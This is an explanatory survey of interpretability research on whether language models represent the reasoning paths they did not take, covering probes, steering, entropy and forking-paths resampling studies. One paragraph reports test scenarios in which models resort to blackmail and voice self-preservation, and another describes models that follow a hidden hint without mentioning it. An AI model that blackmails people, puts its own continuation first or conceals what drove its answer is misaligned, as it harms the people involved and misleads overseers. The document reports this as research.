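# Whether language models internally represent the alternative reasoning paths they did not take

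## What it would mean to represent a path not taken

A language model that reasons in text writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many points a different token could have led to a different answer. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to solve a problem step by step. A book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the task is to find the percentage profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the answer is a 3% profit. The model worked out the cost correctly, but then wrote that it would calculate "the loss", subtracted the wrong way round and answered 3% loss. The researchers restarted the model from many points in this text and found that one token, the word "loss" at position 114, had changed the likely answer from 3% profit to 3% loss.

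The base path is the text the model produced. An unchosen path is a continuation that could have followed at some point but did not, such as one with "profit" in place of "loss". The question is whether the model's internal state just before it produced "loss" already contained any information about the unchosen path, such as the subtraction in the correct order, the resulting 3% profit, or at least the probability of reaching that result.

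### How a model turns activations into text

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard description of how these models work. The model has a fixed vocabulary, often of around 100,000 tokens. It turns each token of the prefix (the prompt plus everything generated so far) into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block gathers information only from the current and earlier positions, and a feedforward block transforms the result. Both blocks add their output to a running vector. The hidden activation $h_t$ is the state of that vector at token $t$ after a given layer.

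After the last layer, $L$, the model converts the activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_t^{L})\big)$$

LN is a rescaling step. The matrix $W_U$ gives each vocabulary token a score, and softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, so that they add up to one. If the only candidates were "loss" and "profit", with scores of 0.85 and 0, softmax would give them about 70% and 30%. A sampling step then draws one token at random from this distribution and appends it to the prefix, and the computation runs again for the next position.

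A model writes its chain of thought, the reasoning text before its final answer, by sampling one token at a time. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. Any one chain of thought is therefore a single sample from a distribution over many possible chains, and Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that studying one sample is not enough to understand the computation behind it.

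### Four tools

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Next-token entropy is the entropy of the distribution over the next token. With two options, a 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.61 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). An even split has 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options, and a 99/1 split has 0.06.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a predicted distribution $q$ lies from the true one, $p$:

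$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the predicted distribution matches the true one. If the true split is 70/30 and someone predicts 50/50, the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08 nats. Predicting 99/1 gives a much larger divergence, about 0.78 nats, because it assigns only 1% to an outcome that has a 30% chance of happening.

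A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some property from hidden activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers, since they take a reading at some layer and leave the network alone. Their version is one linear map and a softmax:

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)$$

The researchers adjust $W$ and $b$ until the predictions fit a set of training examples, then test them on held-out examples. As a simplified example, suppose the activation has only two components, (0.85, 2), and the trained probe uses the first as its score for "profit" and gives "loss" a score of zero. The probe then assigns "profit" a probability of 70%.

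Steering goes the other way and changes the activation while the model is generating. Zur and colleagues used a common recipe, in which the steering vector towards answer A is the average activation over texts that end in A minus the average over texts that end elsewhere:

$$s^{(A)} = \overline{h^{(A)}} - \overline{h^{(\text{not } A)}}$$

In the toy case, suppose texts ending in "loss" average (−0.7, 2) and texts ending in "profit" average (1, 2). The vector from the "profit" average to the "loss" average is (−1.7, 0). Adding it to (0.85, 2) gives (−0.85, 2), where the probe reads 30% profit. The probe's reading flips because of arithmetic alone, so one has to generate text to find out whether the model's own answers change too.

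### The alternatives that are always there

In one sense, every model always represents its alternatives. In the formula for the next token's probabilities, the weights are fixed and only the last layer's activation at the current position varies. Anyone who has that activation and the weights can compute the probability of every token in the vocabulary, including those the sampler never draws. This follows from the formula itself, so no experiment could show otherwise. Just before the model produced "loss", for example, the activation also determined the probability of "profit".

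The random draw happens afterwards, outside the network. If "loss" has a 70% chance and "profit" 30%, the activation before the draw is the same in the runs that go one way and in those that go the other. It cannot mark either route as the one not taken, because at that moment neither is. (Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, is different: there the activation does settle the choice.)

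The candidates also coexist in layers below the output. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a linear correction for each layer of eight models, of 1 to 32 billion parameters, to read a provisional next-token prediction from that layer. Over roughly the first fifth of the layers, the final top token was already the leading candidate at 20% to 35% of positions, and another token led at the rest. The middle layers, about 59% of the depth, mostly narrowed the set of candidates, and most of the extra layers in deeper models were in this stretch. So competition between possible next tokens is a normal part of how the model computes a single step.

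*The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes each step of ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning as passing through a bottleneck, where the activation collapses into one token that the model reads back as plain text. An experimental method called Coconut instead feeds the activation itself back in as the next input, and this vector could in principle carry several candidate next steps at once. Ordinary models also keep some information besides the chosen token, because attention at each later position reads the activations from earlier positions. Implementations keep the quantities needed for this in the key-value cache. Each layer reads the output of the layer below it, so only the last layer's output is unavailable to later positions.

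Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues showed in *Latent Introspection* (2026) that information can travel by this route without appearing in the text. They added a vector for a concept, such as "death" or "programming", to the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed a fixed opening exchange. Then they removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The words in the conversation were the same with and without the injection. When the prompt also contained a document on how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Without the document, the figures were 0.3% and 0.2%. The information was there in both cases, but whether it affected the answer depended largely on the prompt.

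Two related experiments bear more directly on unchosen text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes inserting an unlikely word into a model's reply and asking whether the model had meant to say it. The model answered that it had not. When a representation of that word was also planted in the activations from before the reply, the model answered that the word was intentional. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a similar result with Llama 3.1 70B, where swapping the cached quantities at the user's question changed the model's answer about whether someone else had started its response. Stored activations can thus hold information about what the model was going to write, and later steps can compare it with the actual text.

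The activation before "loss" determines the probability of "profit", which is only the first factor in the probability of any continuation that starts with "profit". The second factor comes from another run of the network with "profit" in the prefix, and that run never happens on the base path. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ possible strings of ten tokens, so no activation could list them all. The open question is whether, before the fork, the model has already computed something about what follows the first token of the other branch, such as where that branch ends.

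### Nothing beyond the weights and the prefix

An activation is a fixed function of the model's weights and the prefix. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that attention runs only from left to right, so the activation at position $t$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested repeatability on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that the activations were bit-for-bit identical across 20 replays.

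A fixed function cannot add information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, worked out what this means for probing. The information that a representation $R$ carries about a property $T$ is the drop in entropy when one learns $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Processing data cannot increase its mutual information with any other variable. This is the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. A model's representations of a sentence therefore contain no more information about any property of the sentence than the sentence itself does, and under a mild assumption they contain exactly as much.

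Representing a path not taken has to mean more than having an activation from which that path could be computed. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard models, two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. Billions of tests on six models found no collisions. A single activation therefore identifies the entire prefix in principle, and anyone with the prefix and the weights can run the model forward and compute the probability of every continuation. In this sense the activation contains every unchosen path, but so does an activation in an untrained network with random weights, which the proof also covers.

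What differs between networks is how much work a reader still has to do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of an intercepted message in code. It carries full information about the enemy's plans in the classical sense, and nobody can read the plans off it. They define usable information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, for instance all linear ones:

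$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Each term is the lowest average prediction error that any predictor in the set can reach, the first without seeing $X$ and the second after seeing it. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the truth. Computation can increase this quantity, as decrypting the message does. Alain and Bengio had seen this effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier. A linear probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of test images, and a probe after the last block of layers misclassified 31%, though no layer had added any information about the image.

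The book problem works the same way. "Sold for 27.50 with a 10% profit" determines a cost of 25.00, but finding that cost requires a division. If a simple probe can read 25.00 from an activation, the model has probably done the division. The standard objection to this kind of evidence is that the probe may have done the work itself or picked up a cue in the text. Asking whether a model represents an unchosen path likewise means asking how much of that path it has computed and how easily the result can be read from its activations.

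### Four claims to keep apart

Researchers disagree about what counts as representing something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of the term in neuroscience, philosophy and computer science into three levels. At the loosest, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. A stricter usage requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals and in a format the system could use. The strictest requires the system to actually use it. For unchosen paths, Sion separates the content of a possible future from the process that constructs it and from its causal influence on the choice. Adding the more modest claim that a model represents the odds of such a future gives four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence, or none, for the next.

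The weakest claim is that activations predict the outcome distribution $o_t$, the share of each final answer when researchers sample many continuations from token $t$. A probe that predicts "70% profit, 30% loss" before the fork would support this claim, but it would not show that the activation represents any step of either path. The activation might contain little more than a signal that the model often gets this kind of problem wrong.

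A stronger claim is that activations contain a particular unchosen path. On the book problem, that would mean reading the difference of 0.75, or the step "25.75 − 25.00", from the activation in a run that then went towards "loss". Even a successful reading would need careful interpretation, because an activation can hold information about later text without the model representing an alternative path. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, contrast two ways this can happen. In "pre-caching", the model computes something now because it will help later. With "breadcrumbs", whatever helps to predict the present token happens to help with later ones too. They trained models in which errors at later positions could not shape the computation at earlier ones. With a small GPT-2 this reduced performance only slightly, which favours breadcrumbs, but pre-caching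 mattered more in a model of 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favours breadcrumbs, for Gemma 2, because a linear map trained to predict up to five tokens ahead relied less on pre-cached features than on those serving the immediate prediction. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the simpler example of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, whose output a probe can predict far ahead even though the counting would not be considered planning.

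A further claim is that the model compares alternatives, working out where each one leads before it commits. Sion's reference point is a study by the neuroscientists Johnson and Redish, who recorded activity in the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze. The positions they decoded from this activity moved ahead of the rat, sometimes down one arm and then down the other. Decoding an alternative from a language model is much weaker evidence of comparison, because the same content could come from a stored association, or from relations in the prompt that the model encodes without following any route to its end. Layers can't be treated as moments in time either, because they are successive transformations of one representation. Better evidence would be internal computation that changes predictably as the task demands more search.

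The remaining claim is that the information affects what the model does. A probe can recover information that a model doesn't use, as a small network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows. The network takes three numbers and computes three intermediate values: the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. It outputs the sum of all three. For the input 2, 3, 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can recover the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, but the output would still be 9 if the 5 were replaced with any other number.

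Testing this claim therefore requires an intervention. Hanna and Ameisen ran one on Qwen-3 models completing "Someone who handles financial records is". The models have internal features for "accountant" that are active before they produce the article. On examples where a model had correctly chosen "an", switching off such features made "an" less likely. This is good evidence that the upcoming word influenced the article before it, but "accountant" is on the path the model took. The equivalent test for an unchosen path would remove the trace of the "profit" route and check whether the model's later text changes. Steering the model from one answer to the other shows that a direction in the activations can change the answer, but it doesn't show whether a stored alternative was having any effect before the researchers intervened.

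## Resampling GPT-3.5 at every token to see where its answers could have gone

To look for unchosen paths in a model's activations, researchers first need to know which paths were available and where they led. They usually find out by stopping the model partway through a text, sampling many continuations and counting how many reach each outcome. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, did this with sentence openings that allow two structures. "The scientist proved the theory" can continue with "through two experiments" or with "was correct", and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced both. Aina and Linzen sampled 100 completions of each opening, sorted them with a syntactic parser, and used the share of each structure to measure the model's uncertainty.

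For openings like this one, GPT-2 usually favoured the first structure without excluding the second. For openings like "Even though the band left the party", only about 3% of completions made the party the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on for another hour". Aina and Linzen concluded that language models can track several analyses at once, but their counts show only that both structures were still reachable. The model may have had just a probability for each next word, and sampling that word may have settled the structure.

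In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) extended the idea from one point in a sentence to every token of a reasoned answer. They applied their method, Forking Paths Analysis, to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's interface gave them the text and the probabilities of the most likely tokens but no activations, so the study covers only the model's behaviour.

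### From one text to an outcome distribution

The researchers first generated a base path by always taking the most likely token. At each position $t$, they listed up to ten candidate tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%. For each candidate $w$, they appended it to the prefix and had GPT-3.5 complete the text 30 times. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then extracted the final answer from each completed text.

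The shares of the answers after candidate $w$ form a distribution $o_{t,w}$. Averaging over the candidates, each weighted by its probability, gives the outcome distribution at that position:

$$o_t = \sum_w p(x_t = w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

Suppose there are two candidates with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. After the first, 90% of continuations end in answer A and 10% in answer B. After the second, the shares are 20% and 80%. Then

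$$o_t = 0.7\,(0.9,\ 0.1) + 0.3\,(0.2,\ 0.8) = (0.69,\ 0.31)$$

The paper's full formula also multiplies each sampled continuation by its own probability. That would be correct in a sum over all possible continuations, but sampled continuations already appear in proportion to their probability, so the fraction of samples that give each answer is the better estimate.

The outcome distribution at the next position is (0.9, 0.1) if the base path takes the first candidate and (0.2, 0.8) if it takes the second. The average of the two, weighted by the candidates' probabilities, equals the distribution before the draw. An answer that starts with a 69% chance and ends at 0% or 100% must gain or lose probability along the way, so the experiment can only show whether this happens gradually or in jumps.

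### Two tests for a fork

A forking token is one whose replacement by a likely alternative changes the outcome distribution sharply. Bigelow and colleagues looked for such tokens in two ways. Change-point detection searches for jumps along the base path. It first reduces each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start:

$$y_t = \lVert o_t - o_0 \rVert_2$$

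A Bayesian model then fits this curve with straight segments separated by $m$ sudden breaks, and estimates how probable each value of $m$ is. The researchers counted a text as having a change point if

$$\frac{p(m \ge 1 \mid y)}{p(m = 0 \mid y)} > 9$$

which means a probability above 90% that there is at least one break. They call this ratio a Bayes factor. Strictly it is the posterior odds, and the two are equal only if the model considers a break and no break equally likely beforehand.

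Reducing the probabilities to one number can hide a change of answer. If a text starts at (0.5, 0.5), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally far from the start, so a sudden switch from certainty in A to certainty in B would leave the curve flat. The software also tended to find breaks in curves that barely moved, so the researchers tuned its noise setting by hand and added a little random noise to the data.

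Change-point detection also misses forks where the base path takes a very likely token. If the probabilities in the example were 0.95 and 0.05, the outcome distribution would move only from (0.865, 0.135) to (0.9, 0.1), although the rare token still leads to a different answer. The second test, a survival analysis, counts these cases. The hazard at a position is the total probability of the candidates whose outcomes differ strongly from those of the base path's token $w^*$:

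$$h(t) = \sum_w p(x_t = w \mid x_{<t})\ \mathbb{1}\big[\lVert o_{t,w} - o_{t,w^*} \rVert_2 > \epsilon\big]$$

The main results use $\epsilon = 0.6$, which requires a shift of more than 42 percentage points when there are two possible answers. The example shifts by 70 points, so its hazard is 0.3 in the first version and 0.05 in the second.

Survival is the probability of sampling every token up to $t$ without hitting such a hazard. In its standard form it is a product:

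$$S(t) = \prod_{t'=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(t')\big)$$

Three positions with a hazard of 0.1 each give a survival probability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The paper prints a different equation, $S(t) = 1 - \prod_{t'} h(t')$, which gives 0.999 for the same three positions and rises as the text gets longer. The paper's survival curves fall, as they should, so the equation is probably a misprint.

### Where GPT-3.5's answers changed

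The study covered seven tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do | Texts with at least one change point | Mean survival at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| StoryCloze | Write a short story towards one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |
| GSM8k | Solve school maths problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | 0.33 |
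| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |

Most tasks had 30 items, so the gap between GSM8k and MMLU is eight questions against thirteen, which is too small to rank the tasks with much confidence. The high figure for LastLetter has a mundane explanation, since in many of its texts the outcome distribution stayed uncertain until the model spelled out its final answer, then settled on one outcome. In the stories, the distribution more often shifted gradually from one ending towards the other.

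CoinFlip had no change points, yet its mean survival was only 0.20. Many small hazards can produce this combination without any single decisive moment. For example, thirty positions with a hazard of 5% each leave a survival of 0.21. The two tests pick out different forks, and across all texts the number of change points was essentially uncorrelated with the final survival rate.

The clearest example of a single token changing the answer comes from a HotpotQA question about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where GPT-3.5 named Mia Sara, who has the same birthday but was born in 1967. From then on, almost every continuation ended in Mia Sara. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" led to completely different outcomes. The probability of the top answer rose from about 40% for Tunney at the first token to nearly 100%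 for Sara at the last.

On a physics question from MMLU, the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, one of the options. When it began to state the result in the next sentence, the token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. The model produced "9" and completed the number as 9.8.

At both of these forks the token begins the answer, so the next-token probabilities nearly match the outcome distribution. The activation contains the rejected answer only in the trivial sense, as the probability of a token that the model did not produce. In a GSM8k problem about the cost of electricity, however, both forks came at an opening parenthesis that introduced an inessential remark, such as a unit. After "weekly consumption", continuations with the parenthesis mostly ended in $3,528, and those with "by" mostly ended in $504. Both answers are wrong, though the right one, 21, had been the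 most likely at the start. Neither the parenthesis nor its probability indicates that the answer will be $3,528. If the model writes the parenthesis, finding "$504" in the activations before this fork would therefore be evidence that it had computed something about the route with "by".

The correlation between a token's probability and its chance of being a change point was weak and slightly positive, so forking tokens were not just improbable tokens that happened to be sampled. Next-token entropy is an imperfect guide to forking tokens too because, as *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out, it is also high when the model chooses between near-equivalents such as "company" and "company's".

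### How much of the movement is noise

Analysing a single base path took about a million tokens, or about $2, and the whole study cost about $500. Bigelow and colleagues found similar numbers of change points with 10 to 20 continuations per candidate as with 30. But even 30 is a small sample. If the true split is 50/50, the estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a curve can look jagged even when the underlying distribution isn't changing.

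*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, measured this directly. It drew 200 continuations per candidate on 100 MMLU questions, at every token for Llama 3 8B Instruct and at every sentence for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model of the same size. This took 1.77 billion tokens. For two questions, it drew up to 1,000 continuations. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, but sudden changes remained at a few forks. The disagreement between independent subsets of the samples shrank in proportion to $S^{-0.49}$, where $S$ is the number of continuations, close to the $S^{-0.5}$ expected from pure sampling noise.

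This casts some doubt on the 2024 paper's description of GPT-3.5's uncertainty as "considerably more chaotic" than its confident final answers suggest. Much of the apparent chaos at 30 samples could be noise, although the follow-up tested other models and so doesn't show how many of GPT-3.5's change points are real. But the Mia Sara collapse is far too large for noise to explain.

*Forking Fast* also describes an estimate that needs fewer samples. It locates the jumps first, then averages neighbouring positions between them. For Llama at 30 samples, this was as accurate as using 3.3 to 7.3 times as many raw samples, depending on the spacing between positions. However, it was slightly worse than the raw data at the largest forks, and resampling only every 16 tokens effectively missed the forks. Any later attempt to predict outcome distributions from activations has the same problem, because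 the distributions it tries to predict are themselves estimates.

### Resampling models trained to reason

GPT-3.5 wrote short chains of thought and rarely revised a step. Newer reasoning models write thousands of tokens, checking and revising their work as they go. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analysed whole sentences instead of tokens. They used ten competition maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences, and they sampled 100 continuations at each sentence.

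Simply regenerating a sentence is a poor test of its importance, since the replacement often has the same meaning. They therefore kept only the runs in which the replacement $T_i$ differed in meaning from the original $S_i$, and compared the answers $A'$ in those runs with the answers $A$ after the original:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\big)$$

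Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step scored highest. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower, even though they made up more than half of all sentences. A calculation may be necessary for the answer and still change little, because an earlier sentence had already made that calculation nearly certain.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20, overlooking that the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The share of continuations reaching the right answer, 19, fell until sentence 13, where it rose sharply as the model set out to convert the number to decimal instead. When the researchers forced the model to answer immediately at this point, as earlier studies had done, its accuracy was zero. The outcome distribution had therefore shifted towards 19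 before the model could give that answer, so predicting 19 at sentence 13 would mean forecasting the result of the conversion.

The follow-up by Macar and colleagues complicates the idea of a single decisive fork. In test scenarios where models sometimes resort to blackmail, the researchers removed a sentence, let the model continue, and repeated this whenever the same content came back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared for good after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the decision. Planning statements were harder to remove and affected it more. A path that diverges from the original at one sentence may therefore rejoin it a few sentences later.

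In their other experiment, the researchers used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint had led a model to give a wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They copied growing portions of the model's reasoning into a prompt with no hint and sampled 100 answers each time. As the portions grew, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no spike at any one sentence. Reasoning written with the hint also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often than reasoning written without it. The answer changed through many slightly biased steps, so a search for sharp jumps would have found little.

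Forks also occur at single tokens in reasoning models. An informal post, *Token-Level Forking Paths in Reasoning Traces*, shows three hand-picked texts from a Qwen3 model, with 20 continuations per token. In one, the success rate rose from about 30% to 80% when the model recalled the right anatomical fact. The recall began with the word "anterior", which had a probability of only 14%. The post includes no claim about how common such forks are.

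Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, tracked outcome distributions in sixteen open models on four benchmarks. Texts with the same final answer, or with similar entropy curves, often differed in which answer was most likely along the way. In one example, the answer 12 dominated at first, but 18 later overtook it. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained on examples of following instructions, had fewer likely answers than the corresponding base models and settled on one earlier. A probe that predicts only how uncertain a model is therefore does not show which alternatives the model might reach.

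Some decisions vary little when a model's reasoning is resampled. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined whether reasoning models comply with a request or refuse it. The study cut eight reasoning texts per prompt at 20% to 100% of their length and sampled new continuations. Even from the first 20% of a text, most continuations kept the same decision. The study also found that 70% to 97% of prompts had the same outcome with reasoning as without it.

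### Deciding on the fly or planning ahead

Bigelow and colleagues interpret their forks by suggesting that people usually have some intention before they speak, whereas language models may "truly decide what to say next on the fly". In their example, a person who accidentally says that Billy woke up in a "hole" instead of a "hotel" will correct the slip, but a language model might continue with a story about a hole.

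Their data do rule out one kind of planning where the outcomes split 69/31, namely a firm commitment in the activations to one answer that would hold whichever next few tokens were sampled. Every run from a given prefix starts from the same activations, so such a commitment would lead nearly all continuations to that answer.

A model might still have worked out where both branches lead, but resampling cannot show whether it has. In the electricity problem, one network could compute before the fork that the parenthesis leads to $3,528 and "by" leads to $504, while another computes only the probabilities of the two tokens. If both networks assign the same next-token probabilities after every prefix, they have exactly the same outcome distributions, because $o_t$ depends only on those probabilities.

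Stable outcomes are just as ambiguous. A model that correctly tracks the coin one flip at a time would produce the same flat curve on CoinFlip as a model that had decided on its answer from the start, which is how Bigelow and colleagues describe GPT-3.5. The early refusals in the safety study can also be read either way.

Activations can separate these cases. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, the probes could decode the final answer from the activations long before another model could predict it from the text. This gap was smaller on hard science questions, which fits a model that is still working towards its answer. At sentence 13 of the binary-digits problem, the model was also still working towards its answer, with most of the computation yet to come.

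## Uncertain wording and uncertain answers in reasoning models

To save computation, researchers often look for forks in the reasoning by finding tokens with high next-token entropy. A model computes the next-token distribution whenever it runs, whereas resampling requires generating many continuations at every token. But this entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, which can differ greatly from uncertainty about the final answer.

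Suppose a model is about to write "so" or "thus", each with a probability of 50%, and 70% of continuations reach the right answer after either word. The next-token entropy is one bit (0.69 nats), but the choice of word doesn't change the outcome distribution, which stays at 70% right and 30% wrong.

Now suppose the model takes a wrong step that had 99% probability, and the correct step had the remaining 1%. The entropy is only about 0.08 bits. If the wrong step always leads to a wrong answer and the correct step always leads to the right one, this token determines the answer, but a search for high-entropy tokens would miss it.

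A very likely token barely changes the outcome distribution. If a wrong token has a probability of 99% and any other token would lead to the right answer, choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of a right answer from 1% to zero. The change can be much larger when a confident mistake runs over many tokens. If each of 50 tokens in a wrong derivation has a probability of 99%, the whole derivation has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If any departure from it would lead to the right answer, the chance of a right answer falls from about 39% to zero over those 50 tokens, while the next-token entropy never rises above 0.08 bits.

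Information theory connects the two kinds of uncertainty. The information that the next token carries about the final answer $A$ is the average divergence between the outcome distributions after and before the choice, and it cannot exceed the next-token entropy:

$$I(A; x_t) = \sum_w p(w)\,\mathrm{KL}(o_{t,w}\,\|\,o_t) \;\le\; H(x_t)$$

"So" and "thus" carry none of the one bit they could carry. The confident wrong step carries all of its 0.08 bits.

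Most of the entropy in a whole chain of thought cannot be about the answer. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) reports an average of 0.45 nats (0.65 bits) per token for a small reasoning model solving competition maths problems. At that rate, a text of 1,000 tokens contains about 650 bits. If four answers are equally likely at the start, the tokens can reveal at most two bits about the answer. The other 648 bits concern wording and different routes to the same answer.

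### When high entropy does mark a fork

Entropy is still useful for finding forks, since a token with almost none has hardly any alternatives. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and the top 20% were above 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", while those with the lowest were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas.

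Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, although they selected them by entropy and not by resampling outcomes. Their evidence that these tokens matter comes from two experiments. In the first, they varied the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens the next-token distribution when raised and sharpens it when lowered. Lowering it at the high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it at the other tokens.

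In the second experiment, they trained models by reinforcement learning, which makes the choices in successful solutions more likely, but let only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy contribute to the updates. Qwen3-32B trained this way scored 56.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 45.6% when all tokens contributed. For the 8B model, the two methods were about equal, and training on only the other 80% of tokens made it clearly worse. Many of the choices that decide whether a solution succeeds are therefore among the high-entropy tokens, though the experiment does not show that most high-entropy tokens are such choices.

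Papamichalis and Ruane tried to separate the two kinds. They divided the vocabulary into connectives and formatting on one side and everything else, which they call content, on the other. If $s$ is the total probability of the first group, the entropy splits exactly:

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C}$$

$H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about which group comes next, and $H^S$ and $H^C$ are the entropies within each group. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of writing a connective, with "so" and "thus" equally likely, and otherwise always writes "12". The total entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 bits, even though the content is certain.

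In models trained on mathematics or on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, 26% to 41% of the most uncertain fifth of tokens involved uncertainty about connectives and formatting. But connectives are not always interchangeable. In one of these models, the choice of connective carried 1.16 bits of information about the next content token, so what follows "wait" tends to differ from what follows "so". This figure does not measure whether the final answer differs.

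*Fork-Think with Confidence* gives some practical evidence that low confidence marks useful places to branch. Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) generated the start of one solution, found its least confident token, sampled 32 continuations from there and took a majority vote. This used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than sampling 32 solutions from the beginning, usually with similar accuracy. Some of the saving comes from generating the opening only once. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark genuine forks.

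### Entropy over meanings

Researchers had already found a way to exclude differences in wording when measuring uncertainty in question answering. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy over these groups. If a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times, the entropy over the exact strings is 1.57 bits, but the semantic entropy is zero.

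Semantic entropy was meant to detect made-up answers that change from sample to sample. Farquhar and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy reached 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed from the probabilities of the token sequences. It can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, because the entropy is then zero. It also depends on how the software groups the answers, and in one case the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

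When a reasoning problem has a short final answer, continuations are usually easy to group by their final answers. The entropy of the outcome distribution $o_t$ is then the semantic entropy of the continuations from token $t$.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tested whether they could estimate semantic entropy from a model's activations without sampling at test time. They computed semantic entropy from ten answers per question, labelled each question high or low, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from one activation. Across several models and question sets, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95. The probes did only slightly worse on the activation at the last token of the question, before the model wrote any of its answer.

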